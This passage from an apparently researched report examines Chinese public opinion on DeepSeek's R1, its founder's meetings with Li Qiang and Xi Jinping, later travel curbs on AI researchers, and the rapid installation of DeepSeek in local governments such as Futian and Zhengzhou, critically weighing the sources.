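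Besides the century of humiliation, Afra points to the shame of being called a copycat. Many Chinese engineers resent the assumption that their work is stolen. She quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu, who has watched Chinese programmers give away their code and then fix bugs day and night for foreign companies that use it, "for the validation and approval". On this account, praise from Silicon Valley mattered so much because it had been withheld for so long.

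Afra's explanation is plausible and clearly describes something she and people around her felt, but her evidence comes mostly from technology circles and her own social media timeline. A reader who lives in China commented under the essay that they had seen very little new optimism there. The reader cited the historian Xu Jilin, who thinks young Chinese people care more about practical life than grand theories, and suggested that slow growth had lowered young people's expectations.

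### Counting posts on Weibo

The most useful count of Weibo opinion is by Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*. They collected 86,008 posts about DeepSeek and kept 59,679 after removing unusable ones. They labelled 10,000 posts by hand as positive, neutral or negative and used these to train and check BERT, a language model, which then classified the rest. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, 46.3% of the posts were positive, 39.6% neutral and 14.0% negative.

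Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one but made up less than half of the total. The model that sorted the posts agreed with the human labels 82% of the time. Its 18% error rate is larger than the 14% share of posts it labelled negative, so the true negative share could be noticeably higher or lower.

"Positive" also covers much more than pride. A student pleased with help on an essay would count the same as a patriot celebrating the fall in Nvidia's shares. Lin and colleagues looked for topics as well as moods, using a method that groups words that tend to occur together, and found nine main ones. Industrial change, technological self-reliance and rivalry with the United States were prominent. Earlier studies of posts about ChatGPT had found more interest in education, writing and productivity. The contrast suggests that people discussed DeepSeek in unusually national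 terms, but it doesn't give percentages for national pride, practical use or fear of losing a job. The typical worries about DeepSeek were data security, stability, dependence on hardware and geopolitical risk.

The daily number of posts peaked at 2,309 on 27 January, when the app reached the top of the American chart, an event seen as a turning point in China's destiny. The second peak was almost as high, with 1,989 posts on 19 March, when Weibo built DeepSeek into its own AI search tool.

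Another research team reported a sample of 253,280 Weibo posts from the first thirteen days, 20 January to 1 February. They found fewer than 500 posts a day until 24 January, a rapid rise from the 25th, and a peak of more than 4,000 on the 28th. After that, daily peaks still passed 2,000. These counts are too low for a sample of that size, since even 5,000 posts every day would total only 65,000. The team elsewhere calls the items in its sample "interactions", so the total may include reposts and comments. The trend is more believable than the counts, because it fits other reports that most Chinese people first heard of DeepSeek on the weekend of 25 January.

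Early posts in this sample were mostly neutral and shared information. Between 25 and 28 January the mood swung between strongly positive and strongly negative, sometimes within hours, as some users celebrated a national achievement and others doubted that DeepSeek was as good as foreign models. The team's software identified six themes: competition with the United States, the technical breakthrough, users' experiences, financial markets, social influence and information security. Jobs were not a separate theme, which may be because few people had thought about them yet, or because those who had were posting about AI in general without mentioning DeepSeek.

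The same team built a computer model of the debate in which artificial users reacted to one another. From this simulation they concluded that ordinary users were the most enthusiastic, particularly about competition with America, and that experts were more measured. This sounds right, but it largely reflects the team's own settings, which made the artificial "ordinary users" more emotional and more drawn to the subject of competition. Some of those settings came from real posts, so the result isn't arbitrary.

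### One star for a busy server

People who reviewed the app were much less happy. In *Understanding user experience in generative AI application*, Zhou and Zhou (2026) gathered 8,469 Chinese-language app store reviews posted between 11 January and 21 April 2025, and kept the 5,362 with usable content. Of these, 42.2% gave DeepSeek one star and 14.1% gave it two. Only 30.3% gave it four or five.

The reason was usually mundane. The largest group of reviews, 1,332, complained that the server was busy. Far more people wanted to use DeepSeek's free model than its computers could handle, and for weeks many got an error message instead of an answer. Another 233 reviews asked for a version that worked properly on tablets. Users also complained about failed logins, limits on conversation length and strange replies, and some simply called the app "garbage".

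Some of these reviews express pride, and their share can be roughly estimated. Zhou and Zhou found two groups, totalling 245 reviews, that praised or encouraged domestic AI. They made up about 4.6% of the sample, compared with 25% about busy servers. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since the software left some reviews ungrouped and a proud user might have written about something else. Most of the patriotic reviews gave high ratings. Another favourable group praised the app for being free, open-source and without advertisements.

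Neither the reviews nor the Weibo posts are a representative sample of the Chinese public. Zhou and Zhou point out that people with extreme experiences are the most likely to write reviews, and someone who has just been locked out of an app has an obvious reason to. People post on Weibo for an audience, often about whatever is already trending. The same person could easily share a hashtag about American panic one day and give DeepSeek one star the next, especially since the publicity helped overload the servers.

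The reviews are still a useful correction. People in China who judged DeepSeek as a product mostly wanted it to work, and they don't seem to have been much more patient with it because it was Chinese.

### Doubts about the achievement itself

Some people questioned the triumph, and a state-owned magazine printed their doubts. In its February profile of Liang, Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that journalists had told DeepSeek's chatbot to act as a reporter and question its own founder. The chatbot wrote a hostile question. It said that some developers attributed the low training cost to a smaller model or to cheap computing power that High-Flyer had stockpiled early, and asked Liang whether he would admit that his advantage was financial arbitrage rather than better algorithms. The magazine commented that this covered almost all of the controversy around DeepSeek, and added that R1 proved only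 that Liang could make a model about as good as OpenAI's latest.

People also worried about security. Common terms in the thirteen-day Weibo sample included "privacy", "data mining" and "leakage risk", and one group of app reviews was about hacking and attacks from overseas. Some of this worry was patriotic in a way, since people portrayed DeepSeek as the victim of foreigners.

Chinese users had been complaining about AI long before R1. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) studied 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Official and corporate accounts wrote about complying with the rules. Ordinary users were more often satirical, outraged or anxious, and argued about misinformation, plagiarism and who deserves credit for creative work. Posts that raised questions about justice or existential concerns got up to 7.3 times as much engagement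 as posts in line with official policy. A hashtag about cheating with AI reached 2.3 billion views, and Zhang thinks it contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024.

Zhang selected posts about ethics, so the sample contains a lot of worry, and it ends within days of R1's release. It can't show whether DeepSeek made people less anxious, but it does show that there was already substantial anxiety on the platform where users loudly celebrated DeepSeek in January.

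### Surveys before and after R1

Surveys found strong optimism about AI in China years before R1, so that optimism can't have originated with DeepSeek. In a poll by the research company Ipsos at the end of 2021, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In 2024 the figure was 83%, compared with 39% in the United States.

DeepSeek may have increased the Chinese public's trust in AI. The public relations firm Edelman found that 72% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI in late 2024 and 87% did in October 2025, a large rise from an already high level. But the two polls were not designed as a before-and-after comparison, and AI spread into Chinese offices, schools and phones between them. People may have come to trust it because they used it. Edelman also relies on online respondents, who in China tend to be more urban and better educated than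 the population as a whole. A survey that asked the same people about AI in December 2024 and again in February 2025 would give a better measure of DeepSeek's effect, but nobody seems to have run one.

### What censorship hides

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* calls Chinese social media an unreliable measure of public opinion because censorship makes meaningful discussion of national politics impossible there. The warning is fair, but it applies to some of this evidence much more than to the rest.

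It applies most to the trending topics. Propaganda departments have learned to turn political messages into hashtags that ordinary users will enjoy and repeat, as What's on Weibo, a site that follows Chinese social media, has documented for 2017 to 2024. State-linked accounts were also promoting DeepSeek on Weibo that week. Four places in the top ten therefore show that the subject was popular and that the authorities were happy for it to be, but not how much public interest and official support each contributed.

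Censorship matters much less for complaints about a busy server. Thousands of one-star reviews show that people could criticise a national champion quite freely, as long as they criticised it as an app. ThePrint found little acknowledgement in Chinese discussions that the chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, and its columnist Sana Hashmi argues that the platforms also censor talk about DeepSeek's limitations. The reviews suggest that her claim is too broad, but it is very likely true of the political limitations. Chinese users who asked the app about forbidden subjects, and were annoyed or amused by the result, would have left few traces for a researcher to count, so their absence from the data isn't evidence that there were none.

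Censorship also makes the remaining posts harder to interpret. People who can't complain openly often turn to irony, which is one reason Zhang found so much satire. Software that sorts posts by mood is bad at detecting irony and can easily label a sarcastic "amazing, our country wins again" as positive. If this happened often, the 46.3% in the study by Lin and colleagues is too high, but no one can tell by how much without reading the posts.

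Unwelcome opinions that survive on a censored platform deserve more weight than welcome ones, because the people who posted them had less to gain. Researchers can also learn from timing, because censors and propagandists rarely anticipate a surprise. The Weibo discussion of DeepSeek took off days before the Zhejiang officials and the *People's Daily* website published their commentaries, so people didn't need Beijing to tell them to be pleased. But we don't know what share of the public was pleased, or how much of that was pride in China rather than enjoyment of a clever free app.

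## The founder's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and the controls that followed

On 20 January 2025, before most Chinese people had heard of DeepSeek, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was one of nine people who spoke at a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang in Beijing. Four weeks later he was in the audience when Xi Jinping addressed the heads of leading private companies. By mid-March, journalists were reporting that some of DeepSeek's researchers could no longer travel abroad freely. Official reports and video confirm both meetings, but the restrictions are less well established because nearly all the early evidence for them comes from anonymous sources.

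### Nine speakers and a draft report

The symposium Liang attended was held to collect comments on a draft of the Government Work Report, which reviews the past year and sets out plans for the next. Each January the premier asks people from business, science, culture and sport for comments. He presents the report in March at the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body.

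Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the state broadcaster's report of the meeting. The speakers were Zhang Hui; Ren Shaobo, Party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied; Liu Jun, an executive of the state bank ICBC; Liang; Wei Hongxing, chair of a robot maker; Chen Xuedong, a robotics engineer; Chen Hongyan of the National Library; Du Bin, deputy director of a leading Beijing hospital; and Zou Jingyuan, an Olympic gymnast. Geopolitechs identified Zhang as a director of the Bank of China, but ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* identified him as dean of economics at Peking University. ChinaTalk's identification seems more likely, since the list already included a banker from ICBC and the next year's list also began with economists. Liang was the only speaker who ran a company developing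 language models.

Liang's remarks to the premier are not public. The meeting was closed, and the state broadcaster showed Liang speaking without airing his words. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) attributed nothing to any individual guest, reporting only that the representatives considered the past year's achievements hard-won and offered suggestions. Liang may well have raised the shortage of advanced chips, which he had called DeepSeek's main problem six months earlier, but there is no evidence that he did.

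Li spoke in general terms, warning of growing uncertainty abroad and calling for more active fiscal policy. He also wanted innovation to supply new sources of growth, and the next day the front page of the *People's Daily* quoted his call for breakthroughs in "key core technologies". Chinese reporters were more interested in Liang's appearance, since hardly any photographs of him existed. According to ChinaTalk, one wrote that he looked young enough to be mistaken for a student representative.

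### Why the premier's staff chose Liang

According to Geopolitechs, DeepSeek released R1 around noon on the day of the symposium, and Liang then left for Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. Officials choose the premier's speakers more than a few hours ahead, so they must have picked Liang before R1 was public, and at least a week before it alarmed American investors.

The invitation therefore can't have been a reward for R1's success abroad. Officials were probably responding to DeepSeek's work of the previous year, from the V2 price war to V3. No official has explained the choice, and some may have known R1 was coming. Either way, somebody advising the premier had judged DeepSeek important while most state newspapers were still ignoring it.

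By 28 January, journalists were reading more into the meeting. Reuters wrote, in a profile carried by Business Recorder, that the invitation showed that Beijing recognised DeepSeek's role in "potentially upending the global AI order". That reasonably described how Beijing saw the company by then, but on 20 January hardly anyone expected R1 to have such an effect.

Yam and Ha (2025) went further in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, written for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. They treated the invitation as a sign of Party backing that could explain DeepSeek's rapid progress. Their other main evidence was that Zhejiang had listed High-Flyer as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. This status brings tax breaks and access to subsidies, but hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have it. Neither fact shows that the state directed or paid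 for DeepSeek's research.

The symposium was also fairly routine. Li Qiang held another the next day for China's minor political parties, its federation of industry and commerce, and people with no party affiliation (Xinhua, *Chinese premier chairs symposium on draft govt work report*, 2025). Liang was not the first AI executive invited to speak. Robin Li, the head of the much larger Baidu, had spoken in January 2024, according to the Xinhua report in Science and Technology Daily (2024). The invitation was a considerable honour for a laboratory with no outside investors, but it fell well short of an official declaration that DeepSeek was the nation's champion.

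### Xi's guests on 17 February

Liang was not on the list for the Zhejiang Party secretary's technology symposium on 13 February, but four days later he went to Beijing to hear Xi speak. Four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, attended the Beijing meeting: Xi, Li Qiang, Wang Huning, who presided, and the vice premier Ding Xuexiang.

Six entrepreneurs spoke, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting:

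- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the agricultural company New Hope
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars

Liang attended but did not speak. The Standard in Hong Kong noted that neither Xinhua nor the state broadcaster's main report mentioned him. His presence became known through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the broadcaster's parent group, and he also appears in the footage. Tencent's Pony Ma, Meituan's Wang Xing and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma also attended.

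All six speakers ran companies that make physical goods, while the heads of the software and internet companies listened. This suggests that Xi's staff wanted to put manufacturing first, even with DeepSeek at the height of its fame, although they may also have felt that Liang had already had his turn in January. Unitree's Wang, who also runs a young Hangzhou company, spoke, so neither age nor the size of the business can explain Liang's silence.

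For most of the guests, the meeting was about the Party's treatment of private business. Starting in 2020, regulators had stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. Jack Ma had largely kept out of sight since then. The meeting was the first high-level symposium on the private economy since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025).

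Xi told the entrepreneurs that the Party's basic policies towards them "cannot change and will not change". In return, he expected them to want to serve the country, obey the law and, having become rich first, help others to prosper. His promise to support private business was therefore conditional, and the Party would decide whether a company had met the conditions.

In *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, an article for Fortune, Gordon (2025) wrote that analysts called the meeting a "symbolic" end to the crackdown. Regulators had stopped their campaign years earlier. Gordon attributed the timing mainly to weak consumer spending, the property slump and Donald Trump's new 10% tariff on Chinese goods. Larry Hu, an economist at the bank Macquarie, likewise thought that Beijing was becoming friendlier to business because another trade war was coming. DeepSeek gave Xi a good example of what private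 companies could do, but he would have had strong reasons to reassure them without it.

### What an invitation brings

An invitation to such a meeting matters because officials, state banks and investors look for signs of who is in favour, though it gives a company no legal rights or money. After Xi's symposium, commentators studied the footage and drew up seating charts to work out which companies ranked highest.

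ChinaTalk described the attention as "double-sided". A company that becomes a "national champion" finds it easier to raise private and state money and to win government contracts. Its founder can also speak directly to policymakers, an advantage that the Carnegie Endowment also emphasises. But the company can expect more scrutiny, and perhaps a request for a "golden share", a small state holding with special powers over the company's decisions. Carnegie warns that closeness to the Party can also put off foreign investors and customers.

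Much of this was of little use to Liang, who had High-Flyer's money and had shown little interest in government contracts. Meeting the premier could not lift the American ban on Nvidia's best chips. The invitations probably mattered more to others, such as county officials and hospital directors who wanted to install DeepSeek. They could now assume that it was politically safe, and many soon installed it.

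### What Li told the legislature

Li presented the finished Government Work Report on 5 March 2025. He promised to continue the AI+ initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy, and to support the wide application of large models. He also promised to develop connected electric cars, phones and computers with built-in AI, and intelligent robots. His list of future industries included quantum technology, biomanufacturing, 6G and embodied AI, which controls physical machines such as robots. He did not name DeepSeek or any other AI company.

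Liang's influence on this is hard to see. Li had already announced AI+ in the 2024 report, and government departments across the country were commenting on the same draft. Two of the other eight speakers in January worked on robots, so they are at least as likely as Liang to have influenced the robotics passages. The promise to support large models was new. R1's success between the January draft and the March speech is a plausible reason for it, but without the draft nobody can tell whether Li's staff added the promise after R1 or had already intended to include it.

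Liang wanted to pursue original research and AGI, while Premier Li mostly wanted companies to put existing models into products and factories.

### MiniMax's turn

On 19 January 2026 the premier heard from another AI founder, Yan Junjie of MiniMax. This time Li wanted comments on drafts of the next Government Work Report and the outline of China's plan for 2026 to 2030. Other speakers included the president of Peking University, the chairman of the national electricity grid and a badminton player. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) describes the same kind of consultation as the year before. Yan's advice is no better known than Liang's.

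Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium* reports that Yan was only the second representative of an AI company to attend, after Liang, and Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* makes a similar claim. This is true only if Baidu, which already had a chatbot when Robin Li spoke in 2024, does not count as an AI company. If it does, the premier heard from the head of a different AI developer three years in a row, which makes Liang's invitation look less exceptional.

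The premier's staff seemed to want more than one kind of company. In January 2025, DeepSeek was a research laboratory that had mostly avoided building apps, and it stood for China catching up in research. MiniMax, which had sold shares in Hong Kong ten days before Yan's appearance, earned over 70% of its revenue abroad, evidence that a Chinese AI company could also make money from foreigners. It had served more than 212 million users with 385 employees, whose average age was 29.

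### Advice to stay at home

On 28 February 2025, eleven days after Xi's symposium, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, according to a Reuters summary in The Korea Times, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). They also feared that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018.

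Authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang advised people in AI and other sensitive industries such as robotics to visit the United States and its allies only for urgent matters, according to The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel*. This was not a formal ban. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*.

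The *Journal* relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but its account is fairly credible. It named places and procedures, and Bloomberg's sources said separately in 2026 that some private-sector AI engineers had been required to report foreign trips "for some time". The *Journal* also reported that Liang had declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February. His refusal is weaker evidence of official controls, because he avoids public events and nobody has shown that officials told him to stay away.

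The *Journal* also reported that the founder of another large Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. At least some of these controls therefore predate R1.

### Passports, investors and headhunters

The best-known claims about DeepSeek itself come from *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, a March 2025 article in The Information by Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu. Citing three people familiar with the company, they reported that DeepSeek's executives had barred some employees who developed its models from traveling abroad freely. Two other people told the reporters that Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before letting them meet the company's leaders in person.

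The travel limits are reasonably well supported, since three sources is a fair number for a small and secretive company. But DeepSeek has not confirmed them, and according to Osawa and Liu, the company's executives imposed them. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether officials had asked for them. A Chinese company can easily impose a rule it calls voluntary after an official privately asks for it, and people inside might not know whether the request or the company's decision came first.

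Employees also had to hand over their passports, according to The Decoder. The reason given, according to Carnegie, was that they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Although DeepSeek gives its models away and publishes its methods, it keeps its training data and unfinished work private, and a researcher who leaves for a foreign competitor takes unpublished knowledge with them.

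Other news organisations made the story sound more official than it was. Osawa and Liu themselves compared DeepSeek's status to that of a "national treasure", but NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* attributed the label to Xi's administration. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first said that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, then a few lines later that High-Flyer had. Anyone who read several of these articles might take them for independent reports of a state order, but they were all based on The Information's reporting.

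The claim that officials screened investors comes from one news outlet and two anonymous people, so it is less certain than the travel limits. The timing is plausible, because The Information had reported in February that DeepSeek was considering outside money for the first time, and many investors would have wanted a meeting. Officials in Zhejiang also had reason to care who might own part of such a prominent local company. If they did screen investors, this did not stop DeepSeek from raising billions of dollars in 2026.

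The evidence is thinnest for the warnings to recruiters. Carnegie writes that Zhejiang's authorities reportedly told headhunters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff, but it identifies no headhunter who was told this. The claim is believable, since rivals were desperate to hire people who had worked on R1, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

### From DeepSeek to the rest of the industry

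In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. This was much stricter than having to report a trip, and this time the sources said plainly that the state was responsible.

Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous. The industry ministry did not answer a faxed request for comment, and neither company replied, according to a copy of the article in The Edge Singapore. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers were handing their passports to their employers,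 and that some heard this was company policy and others that it was a government order. This may be why accounts of passports at DeepSeek had been so inconsistent a year earlier.

By late September, some spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report, summarised by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The rule was not a complete ban, and Bloomberg did not know whether it covered the families of everyone under restrictions. Two people said agencies had already notified several specialists, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The South Korean outlet iNews24 also carried the story, but all three sites relied on Bloomberg, so they count as one report.

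The legal powers behind such measures are much better documented. In July 2026, China's cabinet published new exit and entry rules, which took effect on 15 September. They let authorities stop citizens who have broken export or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The rules don't mention DeepSeek, and they don't prove that any particular engineer needs permission to travel abroad.

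China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, and it was now treating private AI researchers similarly. DeepSeek's fame was probably not the main reason for these new restrictions. Officials were also alarmed when the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. They barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during an investigation, and eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Bloomberg's sources said preventing technology leaks was an important aim of the travel policy, which was not necessarily connected with Manus.

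Carnegie sees the early measures at DeepSeek as a possible sign that a more confident Party was tightening its control. They seem to reflect fear of losing something valuable at least as much. R1 may have contributed to the measures by convincing officials that Chinese AI was worth guarding and by showing foreigners whom to hire. The meetings with Li and Xi probably added little, because a company that had wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American shares would have attracted the security services' attention anyway.

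DeepSeek also remained subject to ordinary regulation despite its recognition. In September 2026 the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and another start-up, Moonshot AI, had passed users' requests to the American model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. A month later, days after the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas.

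DeepSeek and MiniMax were the two start-ups whose founders had addressed the premier, but it isn't clear that this helped them. Yuyuan Tantian, which had revealed Liang's presence at Xi's symposium, used the two companies to reassure the whole industry, saying that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Foreigners could already use both companies' models online, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed controls would not affect that. The controls cover transferring the underlying technology and installing it on servers abroad. DeepSeek had published R1's weights for anyone to download in January 2025, but it would have to deal with the state before doing the same with future models.

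## The rush to install DeepSeek in government, hospitals and firms

Chinese offices reopened on 5 February 2025 after the Lunar New Year holiday, and within days some officials had R1 running on government computers. By 10 February Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had opened the model to all its departments, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). Over the next month dozens of other local governments, hundreds of hospitals and many of the largest state companies installed it. How their staff used it is much harder to find out, but people selling the equipment told a reporter that many buyers hardly used it.

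### From free weights to a machine in the server room

Trivium China explained at the time that state institutions had been slow to adopt language models because the best ones were foreign or closed, and therefore either risky or expensive. An office using a closed model normally has to send its documents to the developer's computers. R1 was Chinese, and an office could run it inside its own private network.

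Many state firms were already looking to buy AI before R1's release. They launched 92 AI purchasing projects in 2023 and 931 in 2024, according to Table.Media. Regulators had been pressing them to buy AI since 2023. Some of the purchases that followed R1 would therefore have happened anyway, probably with another company's model.

DeepSeek released R1's weights for free, but institutions that ran the model themselves had to pay for the computers. The full R1, known in the trade as the "full-blooded version" (满血版), has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several of the best chips. DeepSeek also published smaller "distilled" versions, made by training existing small models on R1's answers. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* that the full model costs at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year to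 run, while a version with 32 billion parameters costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. An institution could call either one "DeepSeek" in a press release, although the small version reasons less well.

DeepSeek's competitors helped to spread it. Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and Alibaba adopted R1 before it made much headway in local government, according to *China embraces DeepSeek in public administration* (Torriti, 2025). These companies develop rival models, but they also rent out computing power, and a popular free model gave customers a reason to rent more. The computer maker Lenovo put DeepSeek's model into its AI assistant, and its chief executive told analysts that DeepSeek was having "a very positive impact" on the company, Fortune (2025) reported.

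Organisations that wanted to run the model on their own premises could buy an "all-in-one machine" (一体机), a server with the model and its software already installed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, wrote in *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025) that the machines appealed to buyers because they kept sensitive data in the building and removed the need to choose hardware or test whether the parts worked together. Amanda Liang reported in *China's AI appliance chaos* that more than 100 DeepSeek-branded machines were soon on sale, some a hundred times as expensive as others.

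In *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, Erica Zhao (2025) found that at the height of demand for these machines, customers bought from whoever had stock. One leading manufacturer raised the price of a machine with Nvidia's H20 chips from 1.3 million to about 1.5 million yuan in two months, though most buyers still paid the lower price. Revenue at IEIT Systems, a large server maker, was 165% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

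### Party secretaries, and cities that wanted to be first

Local Party leaders then told their staff to use the model. On 15 February An Wei, the Party secretary of Zhengzhou, capital of Henan province, urged senior officials to "deeply study and master" AI models such as DeepSeek and use them to support decisions. The city's political research department gave its staff a training manual. Officials in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi, received similar instructions three days later. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, notes that nobody had previously urged Chinese officials to use a particular model when making decisions.

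Zhengzhou Evening News (2025) described the city's adoption of DeepSeek after An's speech. On 19 February Zhengzhou University had the "full-blooded" R1 running at its national supercomputing centre. On 20 February staff in the city's high-tech zone used DeepSeek to help an entrepreneur register a company. The next day the zone finished its own installation and put "digital civil servants" to work. Six days is very little time to find out what an office needs, buy or borrow the computers and test the result. In Dalian, in the north-east, more than 1,300 people attended one training session on DeepSeek, including officials and representatives of over 500 companies.

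Local governments competed to be the first in their area to adopt DeepSeek. Longgang was the first government body in Shenzhen to install R1. Shenzhen opened the model to all its agencies on 16 February, the first city in Guangdong province to do so, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Zhengzhou's high-tech zone was the first district in Zhengzhou. In late February, Li Bing, Ruan Xiaofeng and Wu Fang, researchers at Renmin Zhongke, a technology firm linked to the *People's Daily* website, described the attitude as 你上我也上, roughly "you've got it, so I'm getting it too". In *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, they complained that some places had not thought about what they needed, and that a few had exaggerated their results.

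The national policy behind the rush was the AI+ initiative, which in February 2025 was still little more than a slogan from the previous year's work report. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed instructions only in August 2025, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It named six areas for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. It wanted "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

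Cities rushed to install DeepSeek about six months before Beijing set a numerical target. In March, the central government had not said whether it would use the model itself. Local leaders knew that Beijing wanted more AI, and that Xi Jinping and Li Qiang had both invited DeepSeek's founder to meetings. Installing the company's model was a quick and visible way to show that they had understood, so nobody had to order them to do it.

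### Eight cities, then seventy-two governments

By 17 February at least eight cities had announced they were using DeepSeek in public services, according to China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025). About a week later, Li, Ruan and Wu put the number of government units using it at more than 100. Their figure is higher partly because a unit can be a single department.

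The most frequently quoted count is that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. It comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, and reached English readers through *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Mainland China has roughly 360 governments at those two levels, so about one in five had announced an installation within seven weeks of R1's release, which is unusually fast for government software. But Thome does not explain what "fully deployed" means, so the count might include both an installation serving every department in Shenzhen and a chatbot on one city's website.

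### Futian's seventy "AI public servants"

The best-known case is Futian, a central district of Shenzhen, which introduced 70 DeepSeek-powered "AI public servants" in mid-February. Each was a program set up for one kind of task and adapted to a particular department. Together they covered 240 administrative processes in 11 categories, from handling documents to attracting investment, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*.

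One of Futian district's systems drafted administrative penalties. An official uploaded the record of a case discussion, and the system wrote a first draft within seconds. A human supervisor, whom Futian called a "guardian", remained responsible for the result. Gao Zeng, a deputy head of the district's digital services bureau, said the guardian would be held accountable if anything went wrong.

The district claimed that the system cut work on some documents from five days to a few minutes, reduced checking time by 90%, and corrected document formats with over 95% accuracy. It also said the system sorted residents' requests correctly 95% of the time, up from 70%, and helped investment staff select companies 30% more efficiently.

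All these figures came from the district government. Wang Xu (2025), in *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, attributed them to Futian's spokeswoman, and Sixth Tone mostly to district reports. Neither gives the number of documents tested or mentions an outside check. They also disagree on what used to take five days. Wang writes that it was producing a government circular, and Sixth Tone that it was preparing customised documents. The spokeswoman also said that the error rate was below 5%, which is probably the 95% accuracy figure restated.

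The larger problem is that Futian measured speed and formatting. None of the published figures covers whether a notice gets the facts and the law right, which matters to a resident who has to pay the fine. Any estimate of time saved should also count the guardian's time, because someone who is personally liable for a penalty notice has to check it against the file, however quickly the machine wrote it.

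Even so, some of the gain is probably real. Language models are good at writing that follows strict formats and reuses the same phrases, as government documents do. A civil servant from Hebei province, identified only by her surname, Tian, told the Global Times that DeepSeek produced documents in the standard format and avoided colloquial language, which left her more time for policy (*Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek*, 2025). This is one favourable anecdote in a nationalist newspaper, but the use it describes is too ordinary to be worth inventing.

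Cities made similar claims about 12345, the hotline for residents' complaints and questions. Guangzhou reported a 43% shorter average wait, but credited DeepSeek "and other new technologies", so the model's own contribution is unknown. Meizhou, in the same province, officially connected its hotline to DeepSeek on Friday 21 February. By Saturday its government reported that the average wait had fallen from 32 seconds to 23, a figure based on either an earlier trial or about a day's calls.

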